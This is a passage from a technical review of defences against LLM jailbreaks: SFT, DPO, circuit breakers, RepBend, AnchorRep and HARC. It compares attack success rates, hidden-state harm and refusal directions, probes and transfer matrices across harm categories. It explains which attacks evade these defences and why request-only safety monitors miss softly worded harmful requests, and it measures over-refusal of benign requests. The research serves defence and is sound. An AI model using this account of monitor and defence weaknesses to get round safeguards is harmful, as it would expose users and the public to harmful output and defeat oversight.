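RepBend's robustness also varies by attack. Under SCAV, another attack that works on embeddings, its Llama-3 version still fulfilled 39.1 percent of HarmBench requests, compared with 58.4 percent for the original model. RepBend's rate under SCAV is more than ten times its rate under the input-embedding attack in the main table, so a low score against one embedding attack is poor evidence of robustness to another.

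### SFT and DPO on plain and ready-made prompts

Yousefpour and colleagues also trained both models with SFT and DPO, but they report safety results for these versions only on HarmBench and WildGuardTest. They did not run the white-box tests on the SFT or DPO versions.

| ASR (%) | Mistral, HarmBench | Mistral, WildGuardTest | Llama-3, HarmBench | Llama-3, WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.94 | 53.00 | 22.19 | 15.49 |
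| Safety instruction in the prompt | 20.00 | 38.45 | 0.31 | 2.27 |
| SFT | 4.69 | 15.49 | 1.56 | 10.15 |
| DPO | 25.63 | 36.45 | 3.13 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.06 (misprint) | 2.80 | 2.19 | 0.95 |
| RR, retrained | 16.25 | 16.29 | 3.75 | 7.88 |
| RepBend | 1.56 | 8.95 | 0.31 | 7.34 |

On HarmBench, plain SFT did better than the retrained RR on both models. RepBend did better still, though its lead over SFT on Llama-3 was small, with one harmful answer out of 320 versus five. DPO's results were erratic, as it only halved Mistral's ASR on HarmBench but had the lowest ASR in the table on WildGuardTest with Llama-3, where it also refused many more harmless requests. The paper attributes this variability to DPO's dependence on the starting model.

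These two benchmarks can't measure transfer very well. WildGuardTest is the familiar test because it comes from the same source as part of the training data, and HarmBench is the held-out test. But WildGuardTest includes jailbreaks, while HarmBench here consists of undisguised requests, so the held-out test is easier in some respects. RepBend's relative reduction on Llama-3 is 53 percent on familiar inputs and 99 percent on held-out ones. The resulting transfer ratio of 1.87 reflects the difference between the benchmarks more than how well RepBend generalizes.

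On Llama-3, HarmBench is also a poor test for comparing a loss on outputs with a loss on hidden states, because a short safety instruction in the prompt can nearly saturate it without any training. Adding one of five such instructions brought the model to 0.31 percent, exactly RepBend's score. The same instructions did much less for Mistral.

There is no SFT result for white-box attacks, and the closest available substitute is task arithmetic. It trains one copy of the model on safe text and another on unsafe text, then combines their weights, adding half of the first and subtracting a tenth of the second. On the two plain benchmarks it scores much like SFT. Under prefilling it barely improves on the original models, and under GCG the Llama-3 version is worse than the original. SFT on refusals would probably also have done badly against prefilling, though this is an inference from a related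 method.

### How closely the training matched

NPO and RepBend are the best-matched pair in this comparison because both learned from safe and unsafe text. SFT and DPO used narrower data, so the clearest contrast between text and hidden-state training depends on NPO alone.

Even that pair was not treated equally, since the paper describes a systematic search for settings only for RepBend. Yousefpour and colleagues list values that allow 4,500 combinations, not counting the choice of layers, and the search ran on sixteen GPUs for 60 hours. They also measured RepBend's sensitivity to its settings on HarmBench, WildGuardTest and PAP, three of the five black-box tests. If those scores guided the final choice of settings, RepBend had some advantage on those three tests, but NPO still won the black-box comparison.

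RepBend's larger lead over NPO on Llama-3 may come partly from NPO's shorter training run. On Llama-3, NPO trained for a quarter as many steps as it did on Mistral and a third as many as RepBend did. NPO's white-box average is twice as high on Llama-3 as on Mistral. But more steps might also have made NPO's Llama-3 model refuse even more benign requests, which could be why the run stopped early. Only a comparison at equal rates of benign refusal could settle this.

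The retrained version of RR used a different data mix from the original and did worse than the public model under white-box attack on both Mistral and Llama-3. On the black-box tests, it did worse on Mistral and better on Llama-3. A single method's scores thus vary by several points with its data and settings, and by 16 points for white-box attacks on Mistral. RepBend's 23-point white-box lead over NPO on Llama-3 is larger than this variation, but many of the other gaps in these tables are not.

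### A DPO run with near-perfect margins and no refusals

Training metrics can look excellent without any change in behaviour. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to teach refusal with DPO to Manacá, a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model. In the second attempt, they paired the model's own harmful answers with good refusals. After 153 steps, the model ranked almost every training pair correctly, with an average margin of 1.03 between refusal and harmful answer. But when it wrote freely, it refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. They report that its answers had not changed even on four prompts from the training set.

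The DPO formula shows how this can happen. The margin is the bracketed term in the loss, which is β times the change in the difference between the two log-probabilities. Since β was 0.1, a margin of 1.03 means that training had shifted this difference by 10.3. The reported reward for the refusals was 0.85, so their log-probability rose by 8.5, and that of the harmful answers fell by the remaining 1.8. Training had therefore made the refusals about 5,000 times as probable as before, and each harmful answer about a sixth as probable.

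A factor of 5,000 in the probability of a whole refusal can mean a small gain per token. If the refusal has 30 tokens and the gain is spread evenly, each token becomes only a third more probable. Suppose, using invented starting values, that the refusal's first token had a probability of 0.1 percent and the first token of a harmful answer had 90 percent. The refusal's first token would rise to 0.13 percent, and a model that picks the most probable token would still comply. DPO scores two finished answers, while refusal in use depends on which token the model chooses first.

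Menezes and colleagues attribute the failures to a strong tendency to comply combined with a small dataset. Dataset size cannot be the full explanation, because their third attempt also failed with about 28,400 preference pairs, though those pairs came from other people's models. Model size doesn't fully explain the failures either. SFT with 1,539 refusal examples raised the next version of Manacá's refusal rate on 218 held-out harmful requests from between 1 and 3 percent to 97.2 percent. This shows that a model this small can learn to refuse from text, and that the refusal extends to new prompts.

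The learning rate may matter more. The high-margin run used a rate of one millionth, a hundred times lower than the rate Yousefpour and colleagues used for DPO on Mistral and Llama-3, which did reduce harmful answers. The comparison is suggestive because both groups trained adapters, but their models and data differ too much for a firm conclusion. The test was also small. The model refused in none of 16 attempts, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its refusal rate extends up to about 19 percent.

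This case is weak evidence that DPO cannot teach refusal. Menezes and colleagues did not try a hidden-state loss, so the case gives no evidence that one would have done better. It is a good reason to ignore safety claims based on DPO margins and to count only what the model writes when it starts from an empty answer.

### Circuit breakers and AnchorRep in later tests

Yousefpour and colleagues re-tested the public RR models. Their results for GCG and prefilling were within two percentage points of the original results, but others were higher. The input-embedding attack succeeded on 21.7 percent of requests to the Mistral model, compared with 15.7 percent in the original tests. The Llama-3 model complied with 13.4 percent of plain HarmBench requests, compared with 1.2 percent originally. Some of this gap must come from the choice of requests, because Llama-3 without RR training also scored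 higher in the re-test. For example, the re-test included requests for copyrighted lyrics, and the public RR model reproduced a song when asked.

Later adaptive testing, in which the attacker tailors the attack to the defence, found circuit breakers weaker than the 2024 results had suggested.

Newer hidden-state methods try to improve on them. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks optimized on one model and then used on another. It trains a LoRA adapter so that a model's hidden states on harmful prompts no longer share the structure of those in a second, frozen model, the anchor. The method compares how each model arranges a set of prompts relative to one another, so the two models can have hidden states of different sizes. Other loss terms pull the hidden states of harmful prompts towards a refusal direction and preserve the model's behaviour on benign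 ones.

The main test used GCG prompts from 20 source models, 100 from each. Undefended Mistral fulfilled 36.6 percent of the 2,000 prompts, and the AnchorRep version fulfilled 1.1 percent. On prompts from the 19 other models alone, retrained versions of RR and RepBend fulfilled 1.0 and 1.9 percent, about the same as AnchorRep's 1.0. RMU gave almost no protection, with a rate of 33.9 percent. The Llama-3 results are again not very informative, because the model fulfilled only 2.5 percent before any defence.

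Most of the hidden-state methods thus transferred well to attack prompts from models they had never encountered. It is unclear whether text training would have done the same, because AnchorRep was compared only with other hidden-state methods. Training conditions were also unequal. AnchorRep's 30 harmful training prompts came from AdvBench, which was also the source of the test prompts, though none appeared in both sets. The other methods were trained on WildGuardMix. The RR version applied its loss at layers 18 to 30, whereas Zou's group had used layers 10 and 20. On Llama-3 it produced garbled text in response to most benign prompts, so its perfect score there is not evidence of a working defence.

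An ablation on Mistral also complicates the explanation. Wertheizer and colleagues call the repulsion from the anchor the core security mechanism, but when they set its weight to zero, the ASR fell slightly, to zero, and over-refusal rose by 32 points. The other terms could evidently stop these attacks without the repulsion, and its measurable effect was to make the refusals more selective. One of those other terms is ordinary SFT on refusal text, with a small weight, so AnchorRep on Mistral is another mixture of the two kinds of training.

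They also attacked five defended models directly, using five methods. The attack success rate fell in 21 of the 25 combinations and rose in none. An embedding attack still succeeded 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two largest models, each with 14 billion parameters. The scoring is more lenient toward the defense than HarmBench's, because a manual check reclassified fluent answers without usable content as failed attacks.

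On Llama-3, the success rate of TAP, an attack that rephrases a request until the model complies, fell only from 50 to 42 percent. Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that an attack can change a request's meaning without passing through the part of hidden-state space that their loss alters.

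## Checking whether jailbreaks move the representation that was trained

A jailbreak may defeat a hidden-state defence because the model's usual pattern for harmful requests fails to appear, or because the pattern appears but does not lead to refusal. Wertheizer and colleagues give the first explanation for TAP's success. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the attack success rate alone, so they measure hidden states during an attack, using one direction for harm and another for refusal.

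### Computing the two directions

The usual method is a difference of means. Researchers run a model on two contrasting sets of prompts, record the hidden state at one layer and one token position, average each set, and subtract:

$$v = \mu_{1} - \mu_{2}$$

The token position matters because a chat model receives each request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the start of the model's turn. Earlier studies mostly measured the hidden state at the last of these tokens. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared it with the hidden state at the last token of the request itself. Their harmfulness direction is the average hidden state at the end of the request for harmful requests minus that for harmless ones. Their refusal direction is the average hidden state at the end of the template for refused requests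 minus that for accepted ones. Either hidden state can reflect the whole request, because the model computes both from all of the request's tokens. The same method can be used to compare languages and follow long conversations.

To score a new prompt, Zhao and colleagues compare its hidden state h with both averages:

$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{harmful}) - \cos(h, \mu_{harmless})$$

A positive harm score means that the state is closer in angle to the harmful average. The score is the mean of its values at every layer. The refusal score is calculated the same way, but at the end of the template and with the averages for refused and accepted requests. Other papers use a simpler measure, the cosine between h and the direction v.

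In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers. At the end of the request, the harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (4, −3), so the harmfulness direction is (0, 6). At the end of the template, the refused average is (3, 4) and the accepted average is (−3, 4), so the refusal direction is (6, 0). The table gives scores for three invented versions of the lottery request.

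| Version | State at end of request | Harm score | Cosine with harmfulness direction | State at end of template | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.80 | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Role-play | (12, 5) | 0.46 | 0.38 | (−5, 12) | −0.46 |
| Persuasive | (12, −5) | −0.46 | −0.38 | (−5, 12) | −0.46 |

The role-play version has a cosine of 0.97 with the harmful average and 0.51 with the harmless average, so its harm score is 0.46. The model would answer both disguised versions, but only the role-play version still has a positive harm score. Zhao and colleagues call these scores the model's beliefs about harm and refusal, but comparing angles isn't enough to show that the model has such beliefs.

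### Evidence that harm and refusal are separate

Zhao and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. When they removed the template tokens after the request, Llama-3's refusal rate on plain harmful requests fell from 96 to 59 percent, and the other two models' rates fell by 15 and 17 points. Refusal therefore seems to form partly at those tokens.

At the end of the request, the hidden states for harmful requests that a model had answered were on average closer to those for harmful requests it had refused, and the states for harmless requests it had refused were closer to those for harmless requests it had answered. At the end of the template, the states instead grouped by whether the model refused.

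Adding either direction to the hidden states of harmless requests could make the models refuse them. Llama-3 refused up to 94 percent of these requests with the harmfulness direction added and 100 percent with the refusal direction, but the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

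This experiment shows convincingly that the directions have different effects. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction carries no information about harm, because a push towards refusal would produce the answer "No" whatever else it changed. The two interventions also covered different sets of tokens, since the refusal direction had almost no effect until it was applied to the question and the template tokens as well.

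The harmfulness direction also varies with the kind of harm. In Qwen2, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal directions. Subtracting the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests in that category made the model answer "No" to the harm question every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for only 32 percent of those requests, and subtracting the average over all categories did so for 52 percent. A loss built on one average direction may therefore affect some kinds of harm more than others.

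### Jailbreaks that leave the harm score positive

Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a prompt whenever its harm score is positive. The detection rate on harmful prompts that the models had answered shows how often the score stayed positive.

| Share with a positive harm score (%) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix (GCG) | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
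| Jailbreak template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| No jailbreak | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |

Suffixes suppressed refusal but almost never made a prompt look harmless. Templates did the same on the Llama models. Persuasive rewording made more than half of the successful prompts look harmless on Llama-2 and a quarter of them on Qwen2. In the last row, more than 40 percent of the plain harmful requests that Llama-3 and Qwen2 answered already had a negative harm score. This fits less well with the idea that models represent a request as harmful but answer it anyway.

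These shares depend on the examples behind the averages. Zhao and colleagues expanded the harmful set with harmful requests that the models had accepted, because this improved detection. On Qwen2 and Llama-3, the detector caught only 20 to 53 percent of the harmful texts in each category of an OpenAI moderation dataset when it had no examples from the same source. Adding a few such examples, about 50 in one case, raised this to between 83 and 96 percent. The test is demanding because many of these texts are hateful remarks rather than requests, but it suggests that a harm direction derived from one kind of text does not cover all the others.

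### Jailbreaks that lower it

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. They used 352 harmful requests and 26 kinds of jailbreak on seven chat models, but their main analysis covers four older, easily jailbroken models (two versions of Vicuna, Qwen1.5-14B and MPT-7B). For their harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT turn each harmful question into a harmless one with most of the same words. This controls for vocabulary better than Zhao and colleagues' comparison of harmful requests with general instructions.

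Successful jailbreaks lowered the cosine with the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction in most models. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B. The size of the drop did not predict how well a jailbreak worked. The "poems" family caused one of the largest drops but succeeded on only 33 percent of requests to Vicuna-13B, while "evil confidant" caused a small drop in Qwen1.5 and succeeded on 96 percent.

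An intervention gives better evidence that the drop matters. Ball and colleagues computed the average change that each type of jailbreak caused in the hidden states, called a jailbreak vector. They then subtracted this vector while the model processed prompts that had previously succeeded, including prompts that used other types of jailbreak. On Vicuna-13B, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 100 percent to an average of 2 percent. When they first removed the part of each vector along the harmfulness direction, the rate fell only to 48 percent. A random vector of the same length lowered it to 66 percent. So most of the protective effect on Vicuna depended on restoring the harm signal, though something else in the vectors also helped. On MPT-7B, removing the harm component hardly mattered. The success rate was 5 percent with the full vectors and 7 percent without that component. Ball and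 colleagues caution that a single direction may not capture everything the model represents about harm, in which case the vectors would still contain some of the harm signal after the removal.

### Reconciling the two results

Token position explains little of the disagreement, since both groups measured at the end of the instruction. Ball and colleagues knew that a measurement there might reflect refusal, so they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens in the prompt. The drops were smaller in every model except MPT-7B, but the conclusions were similar.

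Attack type explains only part of the difference in results. Persuasion stands out in Zhao and colleagues' results, but Ball and colleagues also found drops for suffixes and templates, which mostly left harm scores positive in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The model also matters. Templates left every harm score positive on Llama-3 but only about half of them on Qwen2, and MPT-7B behaved differently from the other models in Ball and colleagues' tests.

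Much of the conflict may arise because the two groups measured different things. Ball and colleagues measured how far a jailbreak lowers the harm signal compared with the plain request, while Zhao and colleagues checked whether the signal stays on the harmful side. The role-play version of the lottery request fits both results, because its cosine with the harmfulness direction falls from 0.80 to 0.38 while its harm score stays positive. The two papers are compatible if most jailbreaks weaken the harm signal but only some weaken it enough to make the prompt look harmless. This would also help explain why the size of the drop predicts a jailbreak's success so poorly, since a model could stop refusing at different levels of the signal.

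### Softer wording without a jailbreak

A request can lose much of its harm signal without any jailbreak. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in blunt, direct and indirect versions with the same intent. Gemma-4-31B, which is much larger and newer than the models above, had eight attempts at each version. It answered 12 of the blunt requests at least once, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. For most of the newly answered requests, at least one answer was harmful when judged against the original request.

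The harm signal fell as requests became less blunt. Karne measured it at the end of the request, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts. It fell by 3.8 standard deviations on average for the 344 requests that the model refused when blunt but answered in a softer version. At every level of bluntness, answered requests scored between 1.2 and 1.5, and refused ones between 3.1 and 4.9. The answered requests looked slightly more harmful than the average benign prompt, but not by enough for a detector to reliably tell them apart from benign prompts.

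Karne also tested three monitors that read Gemma's hidden states on the request, including a version of Latent Guard, with thresholds set to flag 1 percent of benign prompts. They caught 21 to 24 percent of the indirect requests that the model answered, compared with 66 to 71 percent of those it refused. The best text classifier caught 55 percent of the answered ones. Reading hidden states was therefore no advantage in itself, at least for monitors that look only at the request. Part of the contrast with Latent Guard's original results comes from the threshold, which Zhao and colleagues set at zero without holding the false alarm rate to a chosen level.

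Another experiment suggests that such monitors may respond partly to blunt wording rather than only to harm. Karne measured the average change in hidden states from indirect to blunt versions of harmless requests in Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. Adding this change to Qwen3Guard's hidden states for harmful requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26 to 96 percent, although the text stayed the same. Adding a random direction had no effect. The experiment covered only one classifier and one kind of intervention.

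The remedy in that study used ordinary labelled text. After fine-tuning on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, Qwen3Guard caught 89 percent of held-out indirect harmful requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24 percent. When only the harmful training requests varied in wording, it caught 98 percent but also flagged 16 percent of indirect harmless requests. Qwen3Guard classifies requests rather than refusing them, so the result may not carry over directly to models trained to refuse. But it shows that varying the wording of both harmful and harmless requests can reduce a classifier's reliance on a surface cue without a training loss on hidden states.

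### What a loss on harmfulness can act on

If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harm signal strong, a defence that ties harm to refusal can still use that signal. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that text training can change refusal with little change to the harm signal. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to answer held-out harmful requests, but their harm scores on them barely changed. This fits Zou and colleagues' view that text training acts mainly on refusal. However, the experiment used a small amount of training to comply, and larger-scale training to refuse may have different effects.

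If the jailbreak removes the harm signal from the prompt, a defence that depends on that signal has little to act on before the model starts writing. A loss on hidden states would then have no obvious advantage over a text loss, since neither could make up for a prompt that the model represents as benign. The harm might still become detectable in the answer.

### Harm that is readable in the answer

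*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured three families of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Prompts from DAN, a family of personas, had high values on the harmfulness direction and low values on the refusal direction. PAIR prompts showed the reverse, so a high value on the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal. CodeAttack prompts, which hide the request in code, were close to benign prompts on both directions. The pattern was different on Qwen2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts had moderate to high values on both directions and only CodeAttack prompts resembled benign ones.

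Chua and colleagues also averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed a new pair of directions. The harmfulness direction was the difference between harmful and benign answers, and the refusal direction was the difference between refusals and harmful answers. On these directions, answers to DAN and PAIR prompts resembled other harmful answers, so the harm signal was available during the answer even for PAIR on Llama, where the prompts had not looked harmful. Answers to CodeAttack prompts fell between harmful and benign ones.

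In 2024, Zou and colleagues trained two types of probe on RR's data, one linear and the other a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). These probes point to the same conclusion because they take the hidden states of the answer as input.

| ASR on Mistral-7B (%) | Original model | Linear probe | MLP probe | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 4.9 |
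| Handwritten jailbreaks | 77.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| TAP-T | 85.8 | 27.5 | 26.2 | 17.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 18.0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
| Input embedding | 92.1 | 16.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 11.2 |

The MLP probe's average was only about three points above RR's, and the probe did better than RR on handwritten jailbreaks and the input-embedding attack. Both blocked about 3.5 percent of benign requests. As on Llama-3, most harmful answers therefore stayed recognizable under unfamiliar attacks. The weakest result was on TAP-T's reworded prompts, which fits the idea that rewording disturbs the harm signal more than other attacks do.

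These figures show that a probe can still detect harm under attacks aimed at the model, but the attackers did not know about the probe, so the figures don't show whether it would withstand attacks aimed at it. They also help explain why Karne's monitors did so much worse, since those monitors used only the request, while Zou and colleagues' probes could also use the answer. Karne did not test monitors that read answers.

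RR, too, can act on the answer. Zou and colleagues compared the hidden states of Llama-3 with and without RR as the models processed a harmful answer whose opening the attacker had supplied. From layer 10 onwards, the states diverged sharply within the supplied text, before either model had written a word. The comparison covers a single prompt, but it shows directly that the change RR trained took effect under that attack. For one prompt on Mistral, the change appeared only after the model started writing.

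### Training the two directions together

HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, tries to turn these findings into a training method. At a few chosen layers, Chua and colleagues measure p_harm, the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref, the corresponding cosine for refusal at the end of the template. For a harmful request, the loss is

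$$L_{harmful} = \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{harm}) + \max(0,\ 0.5 - p_{ref})$$

It reaches zero when both cosines are at least 0.5. For a harmless request, the loss is the sum of the positive cosines, so training pushes them down to zero. A second pair of losses does the same for the directions in the answer.

In the invented example, the plain lottery request has both cosines at 0.80 and a loss of zero. The role-play version has cosines of 0.38 and −0.38, so its loss is 0.12 + 0.88, or 1.00, and most of that comes from the refusal term. The persuasive version has both cosines at −0.38 and a loss of 1.77. Despite the method's name, no term in the loss links the two directions. Training raises each cosine separately, so any coupling has to come from training both on the same requests.

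HARC also includes token supervision. One loss term is ordinary SFT on refusals. Another, with ten times the weight, keeps the model's output probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. Training uses LoRA adapters for 4,000 steps. HARC remeasures the directions every 200 steps because training moves the states that define them. HARC selects layers where harm and refusal are most distinct, which were 25 to 28 on Llama and 21 to 24 on Qwen.

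The comparison includes SFT, DPO, RR, RepBend and CAST, which adds a refusal direction while the model runs and involves no training. The tests used JailbreakBench requests under four attacks absent from training: PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack. The paper calls its results attack success rates, but its appendix defines them as an average judge score, rescaled from 1–5 to 0–1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was a vague warning, so these numbers are not comparable with HarmBench rates.

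| Method | Llama: judge score | Llama: XSTest refusals (%) | Qwen: judge score | Qwen: XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9 | 0.632 | 9.1 |
| SFT | 0.157 | 23.9 | 0.257 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8 | 0.324 | 16.5 |
| RR | 0.120 | 11.3 | 0.509 | 5.7 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8 | 0.019 | 100.0 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 28.3 | 0.589 | 12.6 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5 | 0.133 | 2.6 |
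| HARC, then DPO | 0.015 | 10.0 | 0.260 | 5.7 |

HARC's distinctive result is its low rate of benign refusals. Chua and colleagues claim it is the most robust of the methods they compared, but DPO and RepBend both have lower judge scores on Llama, and RepBend also does on Qwen. The DPO model with the lower score refused nearly half the harmless XSTest requests. RepBend's scores are weak evidence of robustness, because its models refused most or all of those requests. This version of RepBend was a re-implementation, and its loss as printed squares two distances that are unsquared in Yousefpour and colleagues' formula. Squaring rewards large movements more strongly, which could partly explain why the models refused so many harmless requests.

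SFT and HARC used the same harmful requests, refusals and harmless dialogues, while the other methods used different data and far fewer steps. The most informative comparison is therefore the ablation, which adds HARC's terms to SFT one at a time. It covers three jailbreaks: PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack.

| Loss terms (Llama / Qwen) | Mean judge score | CodeAttack only | XSTest refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
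| Original model | 0.492 / 0.631 | 0.350 / 0.417 | 10.9 / 9.1 |
| SFT | 0.180 / 0.312 | 0.455 / 0.505 | 23.9 / 33.9 |
| SFT and KL | 0.233 / 0.400 | 0.390 / 0.490 | 6.5 / 9.6 |
| With prompt directions | 0.120 / 0.147 | 0.270 / 0.270 | 3.9 / 5.7 |
| With answer directions | 0.113 / 0.217 | 0.220 / 0.330 | 7.8 / 10.4 |
| All terms | 0.120 / 0.173 | 0.290 / 0.340 | 3.5 / 2.6 |

Adding the hidden-state terms to SFT and KL roughly halved the judge score on both models and also lowered benign refusals. Rebalancing SFT and KL would probably not have achieved this, since neither SFT alone nor SFT with KL came close to HARC's score. With the starting model and the data held constant, a loss on hidden states improved transfer to new attacks. The earlier comparisons of NPO with RR and RepBend could not establish this. The evidence comes from one group, one training run per variant and a single judge.

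The results for individual attacks fit the harm-signal account less well. CodeAttack, whose prompts the model represents as benign, remained the hardest to defend against, as the account predicts. If the harm first becomes visible in the answer, training on the answer directions should help most against CodeAttack. It did on Llama, but on Qwen training on the prompt directions helped more. A weak harm signal before training also evidently doesn't mean that training will fail. Persuasion often lowered the harm signal in Zhao and colleagues' tests, yet on Llama HARC reduced the score for PAP, a persuasion attack, from 0.655 to 0.010, and SFT alone reduced it to 0.037.

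The remaining CodeAttack successes may occur because HARC learned to respond to a pattern in plain harmful requests that CodeAttack prompts only weakly produce. Chua and colleagues instead attribute them to a weak gradient, because the prompts' hidden states are almost at right angles to both directions. That cannot be right as stated, since the gradient of a cosine is largest at a right angle and the training data contained no CodeAttack prompts to produce a gradient.

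HARC also lowered the judge score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. The results at that size include no rival methods, and HARC's advantage on benign requests disappeared. XSTest refusals rose from 4.8 to 6.5 percent on Llama and from 0.4 to 3.5 percent on Qwen. On CoCoNot, another set of benign requests, Qwen's refusals rose from 2.7 to 14.8 percent.

Chua and colleagues tested attackers who could fine-tune the model, and about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC's protection. They suspect that changing only a small part of hidden-state space, which limits the side effects, also makes the change easier to reverse. They did not test attackers who knew which directions HARC had trained.

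## Testing on harm categories left out of training

Unlike jailbreaks, which change how a user asks for something harmful, tests on left-out categories change what the user asks for. These tests are the most direct check on the premise that many kinds of harm share features inside the model.

### How a transfer matrix works

Researchers sort the harmful training data by category, train a separate copy of the model on each category, and test every copy on all of them. The results form a square matrix with a row for each training category and a column for each test category. Each diagonal cell gives a copy's ASR on new requests from its own training category, and the other cells in that row give its ASR on the categories left out of its training. Every category needs its own row because protection may carry over from fraud to malware but not from malware to fraud.

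### Circuit breakers trained on one kind of harm

Zou and colleagues ran this test on RR in 2024 with six harm categories. Each cell is the average attack success rate over plain requests and five attacks: handwritten jailbreaks, TAP-T, a transfer version of GCG, prefilling and hidden-state steering. The last column is the mean of the row's five off-diagonal cells.

| Llama-3-8B trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activities | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical/biological | Mean of other five |
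|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 1.9 | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 20.6 | 9.2 |
| Misinformation | 23.1 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 41.3 | 19.6 |
| Illegal activities | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 15.1 | 33.9 | 18.1 |
| Harassment | 20.8 | 12.4 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 43.2 | 25.5 |
| Cybercrime | 47.2 | 80.1 | 28.0 | 36.3 | 4.4 | 51.2 | 48.6 |
| Chemical/biological | 32.9 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 53.0 | 59.0 | 1.6 | 50.8 |

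On average, the Llama-3 copies fulfilled 2.8 percent of requests in the category they were trained on and 28.6 percent in the others. Training on general harm carried over best to other categories, and training on cybercrime or on chemical and biological harm carried over worst. The copy trained on cybercrime fulfilled 80 percent of misinformation requests. Zou and colleagues conclude that robustness in a category depends largely on how close the training data are to that category, and that broad categories generalize better than narrow ones.

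Closeness between categories cannot alone explain the pattern, because the distance between misinformation and cybercrime is the same in both directions. The copy trained on misinformation fulfilled only 20 percent of cybercrime requests, while the copy trained on cybercrime fulfilled four times that share of misinformation requests. Some of that gap may arise because misinformation is easier to elicit in the first place. But training on misinformation also protected better than training on cybercrime in all four categories that neither copy was trained on, so the breadth of the training category seems to matter too.

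A likely reason is that a narrow category has its own vocabulary. Malware requests share code and technical terms, and RR can lower its loss by reacting to those terms. Misinformation can be about anything, so a copy trained on it has to rely on something more general than vocabulary. If so, the model may well have a shared harm feature that narrow training fails to use. Zou and colleagues didn't test this. They also don't report how many training examples each category had, and differences in those numbers could also favour the broad categories.

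The same experiment on Mistral-7B gave much lower numbers.

| Mistral-7B trained on | General harm | Misinformation | Illegal activities | Harassment | Cybercrime | Chemical/biological | Mean of other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Misinformation | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Illegal activities | 4.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
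| Harassment | 5.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| Cybercrime | 16.7 | 9.4 | 27.4 | 22.4 | 3.8 | 21.0 | 19.4 |
| Chemical/biological | 19.9 | 11.8 | 41.4 | 24.2 | 27.6 | 0.4 | 25.0 |

The training categories ranked almost the same on Mistral as on Llama-3, but even the narrow ones gave considerable protection against other categories of harm. Zou and colleagues describe RR on Mistral as relatively robust to shifts in category.

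### Estimating the transfer ratio

Neither matrix has a row for the original model, so a rough baseline has to come from the same paper's main results, which cover all six settings except the transfer version of GCG.

| ASR (%) | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, five settings | 42.8 | 77.9 |
| After RR, own category | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| After RR, other categories | 28.6 | 11.1 |
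| Approximate transfer ratio | 0.35 | 0.87 |

By this estimate, about a third of the protection carried over to other kinds of harm on Llama-3, and most of it did on Mistral. The results varied widely with the training category. Llama-3 trained on cybercrime or on chemical and biological harm had a higher ASR in the other categories than the original model's overall average. Those copies may have gained no protection outside their own category, or even lost some, but we can't tell without a baseline for each category.

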